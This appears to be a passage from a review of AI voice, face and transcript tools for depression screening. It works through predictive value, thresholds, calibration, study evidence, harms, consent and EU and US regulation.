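A clinic needs to know what share of the people it flags are depressed, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence, the share of those tested who are depressed,

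PPV = Se · π / (Se · π + (1 − Sp) · (1 − π)).

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. The table applies the average best and worst results from the meta-analysis of 105 speech studies described earlier to this group.

| Among 1,000 people, 100 depressed | Best results (0.84 and 0.83) | Worst results (0.63 and 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 84 | 63 |
| False alarms | 153 | 360 |
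| Depressed people missed | 16 | 37 |
| PPV | 35% | 15% |
| Depressed share of those not flagged | 2.1% | 6.4% |

Even with the best results, about two of every three flagged people are not depressed. If each flagged person needs a half-hour assessment, the clinic spends about 1.4 hours for every depressed person it finds with the best results, and about 3.4 hours with the worst.

A published PPV can be much higher because the study recruited a larger share of depressed people. Kintsugi, an American company, tested its voice-screening software on 4,456 adults recruited through social media. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, reported a sensitivity of 71.3%, a specificity of 73.5% and a PPV of 69.3%. About 45% of participants scored in the depressed range on the PHQ-9. At 10% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give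 a PPV of 23%.

### Choosing a threshold

The choice of threshold depends on how a clinic weighs missed cases against false alarms. A clinician who would accept nine unnecessary assessments to find one depressed patient should refer anyone whose probability of depression is above one in ten. One who would accept only four should refer anyone above one in five. Guan and Yin add that a clinic should not use the test results to pick the threshold and should consider its capacity for follow-up. For example, a clinic that can assess only 100 of its 1,000 patients cannot follow up all of them if 237 are flagged.

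Decision-curve analysis uses this exchange rate to compare strategies. For a threshold probability t, the net benefit is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people tested.

Net benefit adds one point for each depressed person found and subtracts a fraction of a point for each false alarm. Referring nobody always scores zero. The next table applies the formula to the same 1,000 people, without the final division by the number of people. It keeps each system's sensitivity and specificity fixed, whereas a real decision curve would recalculate them at each threshold.

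| False alarms accepted per case found | Threshold probability | Refer everyone | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 53 | 76 | 44 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 67 | 23 |
| 4 | 20% | −125 | 46 | −27 |

The worst-performing system helps only in the middle row. A clinic that is very worried about missing a case would do better to assess everyone, and one with little spare time would do better without the system. The best-performing system beats both alternatives in every row.

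### Calibration

These thresholds make sense only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. A system trained on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people will usually overstate the risk in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed. If only the prevalence differs, the clinic can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the odds of depression in the clinic to those in the training data. A predicted probability of 0.65 means odds of 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.86. The odds of depression were 1 in the training data and are 1/9 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are 1.86 / 9, or 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

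Usually more than the prevalence changes, so clinics need local recalibration. They collect scores and diagnoses from some of their own patients and fit

log-odds of depression = a + b × log-odds given by the system.

The number a shifts all the predictions up or down. If b is below 1, it pulls extreme predictions toward the middle, which corrects overconfidence. As long as b is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, so recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking. Guan and Yin recommend testing the recalibrated system on further patients. The group used for recalibration also has to be large, because among 200 patients from a population with 10% prevalence, the number of depressed people could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28.

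### When the system should give no score

A system may abstain because the recording is too poor or because its score falls near the threshold. Guan and Yin suggest abstaining for the first reason when the software has not tracked the face or pulse well enough. Kintsugi's study shows how much abstaining for these two reasons can reduce coverage.

Mazur and colleagues excluded 6,574 (31%) of the 21,472 people who met the other entry criteria because their audio files were invalid. In the validation set of 4,456 people, the system returned "Further Evaluation Recommended" for the 920 whose scores fell in a middle band, so the reported sensitivity covers only the remaining 3,536. If depressed people were as likely as others to be lost at each step, the system would flag about 39 of every 100 eligible depressed people.

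The true number could be lower if depressed people speak too softly or too briefly for the software. A clinic also needs a plan for patients without a score, such as giving them a questionnaire. If the software records them as negative, the clinic will wrongly take a failed recording as a sign that the patient is not depressed.

### An interview study from 2025

Few studies in this field report calibration and net benefit. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) reports both for a system tested on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews. One model used the sound, another used the transcript, and a third used 550 measurements that software had extracted from both. The system took a weighted average of the three outputs and adjusted the result with a logistic regression. It did not use facial data. The paper's "structured clinical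 information" consisted of the same voice and word measurements.

The system had an AUC of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.75. The reported rates imply that it found 8 of the 14 depressed people and raised 3 false alarms among the other 33. According to the published version of the study, it found all 7 depressed men but only 1 of the 7 depressed women. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 73% in this test set, where 30% of people were depressed, and would be about 41% at 10% prevalence.

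The separate models were much weaker, with AUCs of 0.42 for sound, 0.60 for words and 0.57 for the measurements. Combining weak models can help if their errors differ, but the combined model's AUC of 0.88 comes from 47 people and needs confirmation. Weber and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of external validation.

They report a calibration error of 4 to 5 percentage points and call the calibration good. But with 47 people in five equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically be off by around ten points by chance. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities would be accurate in a clinic.

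The system's net benefit was higher than that of referring everyone or nobody across a wide range of thresholds. Weber and colleagues note that it was highest at low thresholds and suggest that the system may be especially useful for early detection. But low thresholds raise any system's net benefit, because false alarms then carry almost no weight. At a threshold of zero, the system flags everyone, and its net benefit equals the prevalence.

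Their analysis also left out the most obvious alternative, giving patients the PHQ-8. The PHQ-8 would have scored perfectly in this comparison because the labels came from it.

### Why not just use the questionnaire?

A patient can answer eight or nine questions in a few minutes, at almost no cost. A system trained and tested on those answers can at best reproduce the result of a form that the clinic could have handed out.

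A rough calculation shows how much the extra step may reduce accuracy. Mazur and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for the PHQ-9. If their system's output carries no information about a patient's diagnosis beyond what the questionnaire captures, its sensitivity for diagnosed depression would be 0.88 × 0.713 + 0.12 × 0.265, or 66%, and its specificity would be 68%. At 10% prevalence, its PPV would be 19%, compared with 45% for the questionnaire. The system could do better if the voice reveals depression that the questionnaire misses, but researchers would have to compare both the system and the questionnaire with diagnoses to find out.

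Supporters have several replies.

**People conceal symptoms.** *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* argues that patients may answer a questionnaire falsely to protect their salary or career. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) add stigma, mistrust and fear of losing autonomy as reasons for concealment. These reasons are plausible, but they are not evidence that a system can detect concealment. Training on questionnaire scores may even make concealed depression harder to detect, because a depressed person who hides their symptoms is labelled "not depressed".

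A proper test would use people who scored low on the questionnaire but were diagnosed by an interviewer. The German trial that Sadeghi and colleagues used included 20 such people, though their low scores do not prove they were hiding anything. A system that passed this test would also raise an ethical problem, because it would reveal what a patient had chosen not to tell the clinic.

**Clinicians could monitor patients between visits.** Some evidence supports this. In the sleep deprivation study described earlier, patients spoke faster as their mood improved. Guan and Yin cite a review of 12 studies, by Plevin and colleagues, which found that improvement during treatment generally went with more facial activity, though the samples were small and few researchers were blinded.

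Estimating severity from sound is harder, and Emden and colleagues got weak results from weekly voice diaries. Patients can also complete a weekly questionnaire on the same phone. Developers of a monitoring system would have to show that it tracks changes within one person, including in weeks when that person records little. Guan and Yin warn that symptoms can affect whether people make recordings, in which case a model may learn how engaged someone is with the phone.

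Speech systems could help people who cannot read a questionnaire, but evidence for this is missing. The main studies got their labels from people who could complete a questionnaire, so they provide little evidence about those who could not. A nurse or a recorded voice can also read the questions aloud, and a new system should have to perform better than that simple alternative.

**The strongest reply is probably that many patients never receive a questionnaire.** Mazur and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues point out that forms and reminders burden patients, and that more clinics now record visits so software can write the notes. A system could analyse those recordings without asking anything more of the patient.

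It would then make sense to use the system to decide who receives the questionnaire. The table assumes that the questionnaire has 88% sensitivity and specificity and that the two tools make independent errors.

| For 1,000 people, 100 depressed | Questionnaires | Depressed people found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for everyone | 1,000 | 88 | 108 | 45% |
| Best system, then questionnaire | 237 | 74 | 18 | 80% |
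| Worst system, then questionnaire | 423 | 55 | 43 | 56% |

Two-step screening uses fewer questionnaires and produces fewer false alarms, but it misses 14 to 33 more depressed people than giving everyone the questionnaire. The real gain in PPV is probably smaller, because a system trained on questionnaire scores may repeat the questionnaire's errors. Adding the system would make screening worse at a clinic that already gives everyone the questionnaire. A clinic that screens almost nobody could benefit if it has staff to follow up with the people the system flags.

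Replacing the PHQ-9 would also remove its question about suicidal thoughts. A positive answer can prompt an immediate conversation, whereas a low depression score from a voice recording does not show that the patient is safe.

### Evidence from clinics and products

The test closest to ordinary primary care used transcripts of visits rather than the sound of the voice. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues transcribed recordings of 1,108 visits at 12 clinics in the American Northwest, made between 2002 and 2006 for a study of doctors' communication. They counted the 253 patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed. Without any training on these data, a large language model, GPT-OSS, estimated from each transcript the probability that the patient was at high risk of depression.

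The model's AUC was 0.774. At the threshold with the best F1, it had a sensitivity of 74% and a PPV of 40%, or about 187 correct flags and 283 false alarms. The researchers chose that threshold using the same visits, so results at a new clinic would probably be somewhat worse. At 10% prevalence, the PPV would be about 20%. The model got these results even though the transcription software got about 45% of the words wrong in a checked sample, a figure the researchers consider an overestimate.

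The model did about as well with only the clinicians' words (AUC 0.743) as with only the patients' (0.736). Some doctors may have already known about or suspected the depression and talked accordingly. The model's output would then partly repeat what they already knew, as it did with models trained on Ellie's questions. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues cite an estimate that primary care doctors recognise about half of depressed patients, so it would be more useful to know how many of the 187 the doctors had missed.

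The companies' own studies have larger samples, but they do not establish that patients benefit. In the large app study by Lu and colleagues at Ellipsis Health, a word-based model reached an AUC of 0.825, higher than that of the acoustic model described earlier. Ellipsis staff later worked with Highmark Health, an American health insurer and care provider, on Karlin, Henry and colleagues' *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*. That study was retrospective, so it measured how well the model matched existing records, not whether using it changed anyone's care.

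Kintsugi went furthest towards regulatory approval. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides by the company's founder, Chang, for an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a prospective, double-blind study that compared the software with structured clinical interviews, a stronger reference than the PHQ-9. The slides report that the software gave no clear answer for 35% of people, but they don't give the study's sensitivity or specificity. Chang argued that scoring the other 65% would still be about 15 times the current screening rate, but this comparison doesn't account for how many of the scores would be right.

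Kintsugi met FDA staff four times between 2022 and 2025 to prepare for De Novo review, the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The slides refer to a De Novo submission, but *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi never filed one and had spent $16 million on regulatory work. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company was ending its commercial operations and releasing its technology publicly. The product never received FDA authorisation, but the closure does not prove that the software failed, since Chang blamed the market.

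The most direct independent test of a product examined the insurer Cigna's StressWaves Test, which Ellipsis Health helped to develop. Cigna says users answer open questions aloud for at least 90 seconds and receive a rating from "Normal" to "Extremely Stressed". *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress* (Yawer, Liss and Berisha, 2023) tested the claim that the tool is "clinical grade" and found that its results were not repeatable and agreed poorly with established measures of stress. A tool that gives the same person different answers under the same conditions cannot guide that person's care, however much data it was trained on.

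Companies can still sell such tools widely. In June 2026, Canary Speech (2026) announced that its vocal analysis was available in the Zoom app marketplace for use during remote medical visits.

None of these studies measured whether patients recovered sooner. Guan and Yin conclude that the evidence does not yet establish better patient outcomes or less work for clinicians.

A trial that measures patient outcomes could randomly assign clinics to usual care, routine questionnaires, or voice screening followed by a questionnaire. Researchers would compare patients' symptoms after six months and count missed cases, unnecessary referrals and staff hours. Without the questionnaire group, they could not tell whether any benefit came from the voice analysis or from screening more people.

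### Harms and consent

False alarms take up clinicians' time and can harm the people flagged. Guan and Yin list distress and stigma among the possible harms, and a flag may stay in a medical record after an assessment has proved it wrong. False negatives can delay care. In the example with the worst results, 37 of 100 depressed people receive a negative result, and some of them or their doctors may take it as a reason not to pursue the symptoms.

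These errors differed between women and men in Kintsugi's study. Sensitivity was 74% for women and 59% for men, while specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. With one threshold for both groups, women therefore had a higher rate of false alarms and depressed men were more likely to be missed, the opposite of the pattern in Weber and colleagues' small test. Separate thresholds could narrow these differences, but a clinic would need enough local data to set them and would have to justify treating the groups differently.

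Consent to a recording does not cover a mental health assessment. Guan and Yin recommend asking for separate consent to recording, mental health inference, use of the data to develop models, sharing, and later reuse. Kintsugi's slides describe software that runs in the background of a telehealth call and is "invisible to the patient". This is convenient for the clinic, but a patient who does not know about the analysis cannot refuse it or correct a misleading result. The slides also describe the product as "language-agnostic", although Mazur and colleagues tested it only in English.

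Removing names from the files does not make them anonymous, because faces and voices identify people and speech embeddings can help identify them too. Guan and Yin therefore want clinics to limit access to recordings, derived numbers and inferred labels, and to decide how long to keep all three. The recordings can also capture bystanders who have not consented, such as a family member in the same room.

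Employers and insurers have reasons to want these scores that may conflict with the patient's interests. COVER's *Cigna unveils AI stress test* reported that Cigna would offer its test to employers so that they could monitor their employees' stress. An employee might reasonably fear that a poor score would affect a promotion or an insurance premium, and so might speak less openly. Fear of consequences at work, which leads people to conceal symptoms on questionnaires, would then affect the voice test too.

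A clinic can reduce these risks by using a flag only to prompt further assessment, such as a questionnaire and a conversation, and never as the sole reason to start treatment. Guan and Yin also recommend telling users what the score estimates and whether the recording was good enough, and giving patients a way to question the result.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Guan and Yin explain that the Act separates emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and that calling an output "stress" does not settle which of the two it is. An employer in the EU who used a voice test to monitor staff would probably have to show that the test does not infer an emotion or that its purpose is medical. The same question would arise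 for a product that screened pupils for depression. The prohibition does not cover a clinic assessing its own patients.

Software with a medical purpose also falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires review by an independent body. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, so a developer has to consider what might happen to a suicidal patient whom the system misses. Guan and Yin note that the class depends on each product's intended use and the consequences of its errors, so depression screening tools do not all belong to one class.

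In the United States, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not legally a medical device. The FDA's January 2026 guidance sets out the conditions, which include restrictions on software that analyses medical images or signals. A system that analyses voice recordings or facial video will probably not meet them, and Guan and Yin stress that calling a product "decision support" does not exempt it. A system that analyses only transcripts may be more likely to meet the conditions.

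The FDA does not appear to have authorised any face or voice system for depression. Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it had authorised was for mental health, although the FDA's list includes six aids for diagnosing autism. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, with no generative AI product for mental health among them. Moen, who writes for the maker of a mental health app, adds that the FDA had published no guidance on such products by late September, ten months after its advisory committee discussed them.

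Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative and some supporting work but forbids them to let it make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions or mental states. A therapist who ran a depression detector on a session could therefore break the law even if they made every decision themselves. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a primary care doctor's use of the same software would raise a different legal question.
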